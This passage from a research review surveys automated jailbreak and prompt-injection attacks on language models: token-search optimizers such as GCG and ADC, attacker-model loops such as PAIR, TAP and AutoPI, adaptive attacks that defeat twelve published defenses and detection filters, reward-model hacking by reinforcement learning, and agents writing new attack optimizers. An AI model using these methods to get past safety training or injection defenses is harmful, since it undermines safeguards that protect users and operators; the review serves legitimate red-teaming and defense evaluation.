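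Hu and colleagues matched ADC's compute to GCG's. Each ADC step is equivalent to about three runs of the model, so 16 starts of 5,000 steps take 240,000 runs. They report 2.57 million runs for GCG, but 500 steps with 512 tests each come to about 257,000, which also fits their statement that ADC used 93% as much compute. Because the two methods used roughly equal compute, this is a fair comparison with the 2023 version of GCG.

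On seven of the eight HarmBench models, ADC had the highest success rate of the attacks compared. On R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, it succeeded 26.5% of the time, while earlier token-level attacks, including GCG and PEZ, had success rates near zero. R2D2's training had blocked GCG's suffixes but not others that ADC could find. Hu and colleagues also combined ADC with GCG, because ADC slows down once the loss is low. AI agents later built their own optimizer starting from ADC.

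Exponentiated gradient descent doesn't need to project the weights back into range because it multiplies them instead of adding to them. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, use this rule for each weight *x*:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{x \cdot e^{-\eta \cdot \text{gradient}}}{\text{sum of these products over all tokens}}$$

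Suppose the step size η is 1, the weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the gradients are (1, −1, 0). The new weights are (0.15, 0.68, 0.17). They stay positive and add up to 1 automatically. To limit the damage from rounding, Biswas and colleagues gradually increase a penalty on positions whose top token has little weight. They also save the best real suffix found during the search.

The study tested four attacks on 200 harmful requests per model. It counted a reply as harmful only if two automated judges agreed, which may be one reason the success rates are lower than in other studies.

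| Model | GCG | Projected gradient descent | Exponentiated gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 45.5% |

The fourth attack optimized embeddings freely and then rounded them to the nearest tokens. It had the lowest success rate on every model, between 6% and 30%, which supports restricting the search to mixtures of tokens and pushing each mixture toward a single token.

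Projected gradient descent beat GCG only on Vicuna, the model that Geisler and colleagues had used to tune it. Biswas and colleagues had to write their own version of projected gradient descent because the original code wasn't public, so some of its weakness on the other models may come from their implementation or settings. The comparison gives every method the same number of steps, not the same amount of computation. Each GCG step tests 512 suffixes, so GCG used far more computation than exponentiated gradient descent, yet it succeeded less often on all five models. On Falcon and MPT, the difference is only five or six requests out of 200.

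### Fast attacks and generous scoring

In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) used GBDA's Gumbel-softmax but lowered the temperature during the search, typically from 2 to 0.1. This let the attack explore mixtures early on, then pushed it toward real tokens. On Llama 2, their method, Soft-GCG, took 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG, and had a higher reported success rate. Adding GCG steps at the end didn't help, so by their measure lowering the temperature had largely closed the discretization gap. PEZ performed poorly in their jailbreak tests.

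That measure is weak, however, because they counted a reply as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. Elsewhere in the same paper, a short GCG run had a 76% success rate on Llama 2 by this measure, while two classifiers that looked for harmful content found no successes. Even with no suffix, 39% of replies counted as successes. The speedup is real, but it is unclear how many of the replies elicited by Soft-GCG were harmful. They also optimized only one suffix per configuration in the long runs.

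On Google's Gemma 3 models, the success rate fell from 57.7% with 1 billion parameters to 33.6% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. They also mention Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, which gives the relaxation twice as many weights to adjust as Llama 3's does. They couldn't separate the vocabulary's effect from that of safety training. They used only 500 steps, so the 0% is weak evidence of how a longer or better search would do.

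Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, avoid mixtures altogether. They argue that rounding at the end throws away the precision that a continuous search has built up, which makes it hard to force a specific opening. Their attack uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text. It starts with every position blank and repeats these steps:

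1. Choose some positions and ask the diffusion model for likely tokens there.
2. Build candidate prompts from those tokens and have the diffusion model fill any remaining blanks.
3. Score each candidate on the target model and use the scores to choose the next prompt.

The score rewards a high probability of the target text, natural wording, and a low suspicion rating from a safety classifier. The attacker needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients. The method is closer to guided token swaps than to relaxation, but the candidates come from a model of ordinary language instead of the gradient. Turbal and colleagues report that it succeeded more often than the other attacks they tested and that filters detected its prompts less often.

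### The same attack on three reward models

Relaxation attacks also work on models that don't write text. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and developers use the scores to train other models to reason. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used the Gumbel-softmax, with a gradually increasing penalty on spread-out weights, to look for token sequences that would raise the score of flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems. The table shows the average score on eight flawed solutions.

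| Reward model | No added tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

On the smallest model, the 100 tokens also raised the average score of eight solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The average barely changed on the larger Skywork model and fell on the Qwen model. All three models take tokens as input, and Tiwari and colleagues attacked them with the same method, so discreteness alone can't explain why the score rose sharply on only one.

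However, discreteness did hinder the attack on the small model. A single freely chosen embedding raised the score substantially, while a single real token raised it only to 0.289. The attack needed many tokens for a large effect, roughly as one would expect from Fort's count of how much control each position gives an attacker.

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to how they combined its scores for individual steps. A solution gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so raising one step's score doesn't help if another's falls. But solutions scored lower with the optimized sequences than with nothing added, which suggests that the search also worked poorly.

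Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to get high scores, found a way to exploit the Qwen model within 100 training steps. The model in training learned to answer every problem with one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The Qwen model gave this sentence the maximum score of 1.0 because it contained no mistakes. The model in training had an easier task than the token attack, since it could replace the entire solution, while the token attack had to leave the flawed reasoning in place. Still, the Qwen model's resistance to the relaxation attack didn't mean it was hard to fool in general.

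### Fourteen optimizers with the same budget

These studies used different models, budgets and definitions of success, so their results are hard to combine. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 optimizers under the same conditions on four open models released between 2024 and 2026: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. It tested each optimizer on each model with 15 harmful instructions and three random starting points, for a total of 2,520 runs. Every run had a limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), about what one run of the original GCG needs on these models.

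Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the optimizers in each run by the lowest token-forcing loss each one reached, then averaged the ranks. Differences in average rank of less than about 1.5 could be due to chance.

| Optimizer | Average rank out of 14 (approximate) | How it chooses candidates |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 3 | Gradient, 128 candidates per step |
| MAC | 3.5 | Gradient averaged with earlier steps, 256 candidates |
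| GCG | 4.5 | Gradient, 512 candidates |
| RAL | 5 | Random numbers in place of the gradient, 32 candidates |

PAL and MAC are variants of GCG, and only PAL beat it by a clear margin. GBDA and PEZ ranked low. HotFlip did significantly worse than every other method. It follows the gradient's best estimate without checking the true loss, so its result confirms how much GCG gains from testing its candidates.

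The optimizers ranked similarly when Ben-Tov and Sharif scored the harmfulness of the replies instead of the loss. The ranking also stayed fairly similar with a tenth of the computing budget, but less so with a thirtieth. Some methods that build a suffix one token at a time stopped before using a tenth of the budget, so their low ranks don't show how well they could do with the full budget.

The benchmark included only two relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, and omitted projected gradient descent, ADC, exponentiated gradient descent and Soft-GCG. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran GBDA at a constant temperature, whereas Cakar and colleagues lowered it during optimization. The ranking therefore shows that the early relaxations are poor choices at this compute budget, but not whether the newer ones would beat PAL and MAC on recent models. ADC outperformed the original GCG at roughly equal compute, but on older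 models.

### What the gradient is worth

In Nurlanov and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, random search did about as well as GCG, but that might have been peculiar to an old and well-studied model. TROPT extends the finding to four newer models, on which RAL, which uses random numbers in place of the gradient, was statistically indistinguishable from GCG.

RAL is more similar to PAL than to GCG, so comparing it with PAL is a better test of whether the gradient helps. PAL ranked about two places higher, a statistically significant difference. The gradient therefore seems to help, although the two methods also test different numbers of candidates per step. The ranks also don't show whether PAL's loss was slightly lower or much lower.

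How an attacker uses the gradient matters about as much as having it. PAL and GCG both use the gradient, but they rank about one and a half places apart. Part of that difference may come from how many candidates they test per step, because at equal compute, testing 128 candidates instead of 512 allows about four times as many steps. RAL tests only 32 per step, so it can take about 16 times as many steps as GCG, which may help make up for its random choices.

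This result is further evidence against premise 3, that search over whole tokens is too weak to matter, because RAL uses neither a continuous path nor a gradient. But RAL needs the probabilities of the target text, so the result doesn't apply to a service that returns only replies.

### A template that mattered more than the optimizer

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested how much the other parts of an attack matter. They used MAC to attack Gemma 3 12B in every test and changed one part at a time, such as the loss, the target text or the starting suffix. They then added each optimized suffix to 100 new harmful requests and had a separate model score the replies for harmfulness.

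Changing the target consistently improved the attack, but changing the loss did not. Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the standard target, an agreeable opening, with an opening generated by a copy of the same model that another developer had already modified not to refuse. This raised the median score by more than half. The standard opening had limited the attack, probably because this model wouldn't naturally begin such an answer that way. Starting from a handwritten instruction instead of random tokens more than doubled the median score, but the results varied more between runs.

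The handwritten template from Andriushchenko and colleagues had the largest effect. As a baseline, Ben-Tov and Sharif used twenty exclamation marks in place of an optimized suffix. The average score was 2% when they added these to the plain request and 72% when they put them inside the template. Optimizing the suffix inside the template added at most about 6 points. When they optimized one suffix for ten requests at once, two of the template attacks scored lower than the template with exclamation marks.

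Soft-GCG had scored 0% on a model of the same family and size, even with generous scoring. A published, human-written prompt could break Gemma 3 12B with no search, but someone who relied on the Soft-GCG result would have concluded that the model resisted attacks through text. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that a filter might catch the template more easily because it is long and explicit. Such a filter would work by recognizing the prompt, regardless of how hard tokens are to optimize.

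## Language models as the search method

The handwritten template that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested raised an attack's score far more than any optimizer did. The people who wrote it worked out what a chatbot might go along with, a different kind of search from swapping tokens. A language model can automate this search. In an LLM-as-optimizer attack, one model (the attacker model) writes prompts for another (the target) and revises them when they fail.

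Gradient methods are awkward for text because they can produce mixtures of tokens that must be rounded to real ones. An attacker language model avoids this problem by writing whole tokens from the start. Its search also needs neither gradients nor the target model's probabilities.

### Searching over ideas

A random 20-token suffix is drawn from about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences, nearly all of them gibberish. If about 16 tokens are plausible at each point in ordinary writing, only 16²⁰, or about 10²⁴, of these sequences are plausible text, and many of those are different wordings of the same idea. An attacker model draws its proposals from this much smaller set.

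If one proposal in 500 succeeds, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent proposals succeeds is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{500}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.86$$

Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries. Suppose the attacker model uses ten ideas equally often, and only one of them works on this target, in one wording out of 50, so that again one proposal in 500 succeeds. If the attacker model can tell from the replies to its first 20 proposals which idea is promising, and uses only that idea for the next 100, it has about an 87% chance of at least one success in those 100. Without feedback, it would need about 1,000 proposals for the same chance, rather than 120.

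A language model can search effectively only if the feedback distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts. Nasr and colleagues point out that scoring only success or failure essentially makes the search random. They therefore had a critic model grade each reply from 1 to 10. These grades give an attacker who sees only text some of the guidance that Anifer and colleagues' genetic algorithm lacked.

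### PAIR and TAP

PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, is a loop of three steps:

1. **Propose.** The attacker model reads a description of the goal and writes a prompt.
2. **Observe.** The target replies, and a judge model scores the reply.
3. **Revise.** The attacker model reads its earlier prompts, the replies and the scores, and writes a new prompt.

Each attempt starts a new conversation, so the target sees only the latest prompt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, by Chao and colleagues, reports jailbreaks in about twenty queries, whereas GCG tests 256,000 suffixes with its original settings.

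A better judge doesn't seem to help PAIR write better prompts. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and varied the judge. The share of requests for which at least one of 25 prompts worked stayed about the same. Better judges only made it more likely that the top-ranked prompt worked. The precise scores therefore seem to matter little, though feedback may still help, since the attacker model also reads the target's replies.

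PAIR can spend all its attempts refining a bad idea. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Mehrotra and colleagues published later in 2023, keeps several ideas going at once:

1. **Branch.** The attacker model writes several revisions of each surviving prompt.
2. **Prune.** An evaluator model discards revisions that have drifted away from the goal.
3. **Query.** The target answers the remaining prompts, and the evaluator scores the replies.
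4. **Prune again.** Only the prompts with the highest scores survive to the next round.

TAP writes three revisions of each prompt and keeps at most eight prompts, so it tests no more than 24 per round, or about 100 in five rounds. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, PAIR and TAP did better overall than two other attacks given the same number of queries, one that rewords requests persuasively and one that escalates over several turns. TAP was the best of the four when the target was much more capable than the attacker.

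Attacks like these often need many queries or a lot of computation and transfer poorly to strongly aligned models, according to Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 116 jailbreak attacks.

### Training the attacker

PAIR and TAP leave the attacker model's weights unchanged, so the model starts from scratch on the next request. Reinforcement learning updates the weights after each batch of attempts, which makes successful kinds of prompt more likely in later attempts. An attacker model that at first succeeds once in 500 attempts might reach one in 20.

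Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker model five rounds per session to propose a text, see the defended system's response and score, and try again. They ran 32 sessions for each task and updated the model by comparing the scores. Suppose 31 sessions score 1 and one scores 9. The average is 1.25, so the update mainly makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the best session. If every session got the same score, the comparison would provide no basis for an update.

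The attacker model's simple early prompts all failed against a defense called Data Sentinel. Midway through training, the model found a few that partly worked, then quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defense. It improved more gradually against other defenses.

Training can also reward the wrong behavior. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker model choose both the phrase the target should produce and the prompt, it learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue repetitions. This earned a high score but was a poor test of the defense. The researchers checked their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

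A trained attacker model can be small. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes attackers with 1 billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models.

### Twelve defenses against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses using gradient search (GCG), reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm and human attackers. In the genetic algorithm, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read earlier attempts and the feedback on them, then wrote new ones. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the researchers chose and adjusted the method for each defense. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

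| Defense | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Genetic | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Genetic | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Same | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
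| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Genetic | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Genetic | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | Genetic | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% |
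| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different task and compares its actions | Genetic | 76% |

The Data Sentinel figure measures the target's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted for the user's. Against MELON, the attack success rate rose to 95% when the attacker model had information about how the defense worked. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses.

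The original evaluations used fixed attack strings or generic optimizers with small budgets, which can be very misleading. Against GPT-5 Mini, a standard fixed injection never succeeded, with or without a defense. The genetic search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% to 81% of the time with one, depending on the defense. Both tests used the same model, defenses and tokens, so the 0% came from a weak attack.

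The study provides less evidence about discreteness. Every attack in the table submitted ordinary text, so having to use whole tokens did not stop any of them. But Nasr and colleagues tried the gradient attack on only one defense, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning, and did not compare it with attacks on embeddings. They nevertheless call current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text, because the space of possible prompts is huge and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. In their view, discreteness hampers gradient attacks, but attackers have other methods.

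### People against the genetic search

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. People and the genetic search attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

Up to several hundred people worked on each scenario, while the search had only one run, and its results vary a lot from run to run. The gap between the search and individual people was much smaller. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. Their combined 100% success rate is therefore strong evidence that all 29 systems were vulnerable, but only weak evidence that a typical skilled person is a better attacker than the search.

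The search missed attacks that existed, as in the known-solution test from 2023. An evaluation that relied on the search alone would have counted nine of the 29 systems as secure.

### GCG and TAP against AI agents

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared token search with TAP, which uses a language model as the attacker, on the same tasks. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent works with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. A program checks whether the agent carried out the injected instructions. The comparison covered 80 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, and used GPT-5 as TAP's attacker model.

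| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, separate injection for each pair | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, one injection for many tasks | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, separate injection for each pair | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, one injection for many tasks | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GPT-5's weights are secret, so the GCG figures for it come from injections optimized on open models. They are little evidence of how well a direct token search would do. Hofer and colleagues also attacked Gemma3-4B, but only with GCG, because they could not find compatible software to run it with tools for TAP. Gemma3-4B was more resistant than Qwen3-4B, but it was also worse at its ordinary tasks, so it may have been less able to carry out the attacker's instructions.

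On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG and took 0.6 hours per search instead of 1.5, though its time does not reflect the much larger computers that ran GPT-5. TAP had at most about 100 candidates, while GCG had about 205,000 (800 steps of 256 each). TAP also had more freedom. For a single pair, it could write the whole injection, while GCG could only add 15 tokens on each side of a fixed instruction. When one injection had to work for many tasks, TAP also wrote text around a fixed instruction, and its lead was just as large, but it could still write much more text than GCG.

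TAP's lead also depended on its attacker model. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the injections, TAP's success rate with one injection for many tasks fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, well below GCG's 24.1%. With a separate injection for each task, it fell only to 36.6%. Writing a general injection seems to require a more capable attacker model than writing one tailored to a known situation.

Hofer and colleagues also replaced GCG's gradient shortlist with random tokens. On the two groups of tasks they tested, random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%. This fits Nurlanov and colleagues' finding on Llama 2 that the gradient adds little.

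An attack with a low average success rate can still work at least once on many tasks. Hofer and colleagues ran four searches and tested each resulting injection six times. On GPT-5, a general TAP injection worked at least once on 30% of the pairs, although its average success rate was only 4.7%. Blunt commands with claims of authority often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. The attacks that worked on GPT-5 presented the harmful action as a normal part of the user's task. Many attacks on GPT-5 failed because it responded with a request for more details before acting.

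### AutoPI and the range of techniques

An attacker that searches only for success can keep returning to the same few ideas. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) tries a wide range of ideas by working through a published catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques. An attacker model writes one injection of each kind, then revises the failures using a judge's comments. An alternative version skips the catalogue and repeatedly revises one handwritten template.

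They compared AutoPI with other attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. Climbing the Hill is an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, and PIMiner builds a library of successful strategies in advance. On the open model Qwen3.6-35B, no attack in the table used more computation, including training, than the full AutoPI sweep. The last column shows how many of the 34 techniques succeeded at least once on that model. For Climbing the Hill and PIMiner, these counts come from longer runs.

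| Attack | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, one attempt | 10.4% | 4.1% | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 5.2% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5.2% | 22 |
| AutoPI, reworking the template | 68.2% | 6.2% | 20 |
| AutoPI, full catalogue | 42.9% | 6.2% | 31 |

Training and feedback both raised success rates on Qwen3.6-35B. Climbing the Hill succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt, before it had any feedback from the target in that scenario. AutoPI started from the template, which succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios, and reached 68.2% by revising it up to 600 times, without any training.

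The full catalogue covered more techniques but broke fewer scenarios. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority. AutoPI succeeded with six techniques that no other attack used successfully, including encoded text, switching languages and fictional framing. Damianakis and Psounis used the same catalogue to write the injections and to measure their variety, which might favor AutoPI. In a separate comparison based on embeddings, AutoPI's injections were clearly more varied only in scenarios that the fixed template could not break.

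AutoPI broke six of the 97 scenarios on Haiku 5.5, and the other adaptive attacks broke four or five. Damianakis and Psounis describe this as a 20% to 50% higher success rate, but the lead is too small to mean much. The fixed template broke four scenarios, so AutoPI's hundreds of further attempts per scenario added only two.

As with the reward models, discreteness can't explain why Climbing the Hill did so much better on one model than on the other. Haiku 5.5's resistance more likely comes from its training. The attackers could also have been too weak, since AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its injections. Damianakis and Psounis did not try a stronger attacker model or any token-level optimizer.

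### Whether better models make better attackers

Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first fine-tuned 22 open models to remove their refusals, so that safety training would not stop them from attacking. In each pair, the attacker used PAIR, TAP and two other attacks on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. Average success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

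Success against a particular target depended on the gap between the two models. If *a* and *t* are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, the gap is:

$$\delta = \log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

In the typical fit across targets, each increase of 1 in δ multiplied the odds of success by about 5.6. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time, and the target's developers then release a version that scores 73% instead of 50%. That lowers δ by 1, which divides the odds by about 5.6 and reduces the success rate to about 15%. If the attacker then switches to a model that has improved by the same amount, the success rate returns to 50%.

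If this pattern continues, a deployed model will become easier to attack as better attacker models appear, while newer models will be harder to attack for any attacker of fixed ability, including a person. A model's resistance to these attacks therefore depends on the attacker and on when the attack takes place.

The gap in test scores predicts attack success only roughly. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. More capable targets may also be harder to attack partly because their developers did more safety training. Attackers' success was most closely related to their scores in social sciences such as psychology. This might reflect skill at persuasion, which the study did not test directly.

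Specialized training can matter more than general capability. The attacker in Climbing the Hill was Qwen3-4B, a small model from an earlier generation than its target, yet it beat PIMiner and AutoPI, which used Qwen3.6-35B. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture specially trained attackers, but note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly on newer ones. Climbing the Hill's success rate fell to 5.2% when the target was Haiku 5.5.

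In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, as attackers. They instructed each one to jailbreak nine target models in ten-turn conversations, without further help. The reported success rate of 97.14% means that for 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one of the 36 pairs of attacker and target produced the most harmful kind of answer.

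Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one of the nine targets on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 235B often revealed its strategy to the target or started defending it instead. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful kind of answer to 90% of requests across all attackers, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%. When Hagendorff and colleagues submitted the requests directly, no target gave that kind of answer to more than about 4% of them, so the conversations made a large difference.

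Reasoning ability therefore helps only if the attacker model interprets its role correctly, doesn't refuse it and can conceal what it is doing. Hagendorff and colleagues didn't compare their attackers with models that lack reasoning, so their results don't show how much reasoning contributed.

### What an attacker model would never write

An attacker model can find only the prompts that it has a reasonable chance of generating. Suppose a suffix of 20 unrelated tokens works, and the attacker model gives each token a probability of one in 10,000. It would propose that suffix about once in 10⁸⁰ attempts. GCG can find such gibberish because its search does not depend on whether the text makes sense.

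Attacker models have also shown little originality with ordinary language. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategies in their genetic search, and Hagendorff and colleagues found that the attackers mostly followed the strategies in their instructions. Reinforcement learning can make a rare idea common, but the attacker model must first produce it. Training can even narrow the range of ideas, as OpenAI found when it trained its attacker GPT-Red against a single defender. AutoPI counters this by prescribing techniques to try, but its catalogue contains only those that people have already described.

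Token search and language model attackers can therefore miss different weaknesses. In Hofer and colleagues' study, TAP did better than GCG overall, but GCG's general injections did at least as well as TAP's on the office tasks involving email, calendars and files. R2D2 withstood GCG's suffixes but not Andriushchenko and colleagues' template-based attack.

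## Agents that write the attack algorithms

A language model can write an optimizer like GCG, a program that searches for prompts, instead of writing the prompts itself. An AI agent that writes a better optimizer doesn't have to write the adversarial suffix, so it isn't limited to text it would be likely to produce. The same program also works for other targets and models.

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and Lin, 2024), an early example, used a language model in an evolutionary loop to propose algorithms for attacking image classifiers. The algorithms used only the classifier's final decision, and on small color photographs they succeeded more often and more efficiently than existing ones. *Claudini* does something similar for attacks on language models and gives the agent far more resources.

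### How the loop works

The first agent in *Claudini* was Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code with access to a cluster of GPUs. It started with a library of 33 published attack methods and the loss each one had reached, then repeated five steps:

1. Read the earlier methods and results.
2. Propose a new optimizer.
3. Write it in Python.
4. Submit a job that runs it on a fixed set of training targets.
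5. Look at the loss and decide what to try next.

This is called autoresearch, after a project in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve the code for training a model. The researchers could step in if the agent got stuck or started gaming the score.

Every optimizer had the same budget of 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per attack, so the agent couldn't lower the loss just by searching for longer. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this budget allows about 300,000 tests of a suffix, or fewer if the optimizer also computes gradients. The final tests used targets that the agent had never seen and included two models that weren't used in development.

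For comparison, the researchers tuned the 25 best existing methods with Optuna, a standard program that searches for good settings such as step sizes. Optuna ran 100 trials for each method, or 2,500 in total, while the agent ran about 100 experiments.

### Forcing ten random tokens

The task was to make a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, using a 15-token suffix and no other input. Ten random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so an optimizer has to search well to lower the loss. Ordinary jailbreak targets are a poorer test of search ability, because an agreeable opening may already be fairly likely and a handwritten template can account for most of an attack's success. The researchers knew the task was possible because the suffix has room for the ten target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them.

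The table shows the results on Qwen2.5-7B. For each agent, it gives the version with the lowest training loss.

| Source of the optimizer | Loss on training targets | Loss on new targets |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best existing method, tuned with Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| The same existing method, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

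These losses are averages over the ten target tokens. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 would have a loss of 11.9. At a loss of 0.26, each target token has a typical probability of 77%, and the whole sequence has a probability of about 7%. At a loss of 2.45, the whole sequence has a probability of about one in 44 billion.

Two of the four agents wrote optimizers far better than anything in the library. The difference between Kimi and Opus is much smaller than the variation between targets, so it means little. The tuned baseline is the tuned method with the lowest training loss. Another tuned method did slightly better on new targets, at 2.24, but this doesn't affect the main result. GLM-5.1's optimizer did worse than the tuned baseline, so the loop doesn't work equally well with every model.

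Fort needed about 8.3 attack tokens for each random output token, while 1.5 were nearly enough here. The models are very different, but this gap makes it more likely that a weak search caused part of the 200-fold disadvantage Fort measured for tokens.

### The best optimizer is a relaxation

Opus first combined several variants of GCG, with little success. Its sixth version combined ADC, the relaxation that narrows each mixture of tokens as the attack improves, with a trick that other researchers had published for GCG. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so gradients can flow back either through the layers or directly along the total. The trick shrinks the part that flows through the layers. Opus's best method is a retuned version of this combination. Kimi arrived at the same algorithm in a separate run, with different settings.

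The next table gives losses on new targets for five models. Neither Opus nor Optuna used the last two during development. (The paper's two sets of results differ slightly, which is why Opus scores 0.27 here on Qwen.)

| Optimizer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus's best | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| Best tuned GCG variant | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
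| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| Projected gradient descent | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 |
| RAILS (random search) | 12.71 | 11.11 | 17.37 | 13.34 | 10.52 |

GBDA and PEZ, two early relaxations, did badly, as they had in Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking. That ranking left out the newer relaxations, which also follow gradients through mixtures of tokens. On random targets, two of these, ADC and projected gradient descent, performed about as well as GCG on average, even without tuning. Premise 3 assumed that discreteness prevents attackers from optimizing continuously, as they do on images, but the strongest optimizer in this comparison does this and converts the result to real tokens along the way.

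Opus's optimizer isn't better everywhere. On Llama 2 it did slightly worse than plain GCG, although Opus had run 44 experiments on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, the untuned ADC beat everything Opus wrote. The comparison across models also favors Opus somewhat, since Opus worked on three models in turn and Optuna tuned only on Qwen. Tuning ADC that way lowered its loss on Qwen from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its average loss over all five models.

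The last row qualifies the good results for random search. RAILS did about as well as GCG at jailbreaking Llama 2, but on random targets its results were no better than those of a model that spreads its probability evenly. Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search did about as badly without its template. This is probably because many swaps help on jailbreak targets but very few help on random ones.

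### From random tokens to prompt injection

The researchers then tested the optimizers on a more realistic task, attacking Meta-SecAlign-70B. Its developers trained this open model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The agents had never worked on this model or on prompt injection. The attacker added a 20-token suffix to an injected instruction and tried to make the model print one harmless word instead of doing what the user asked.

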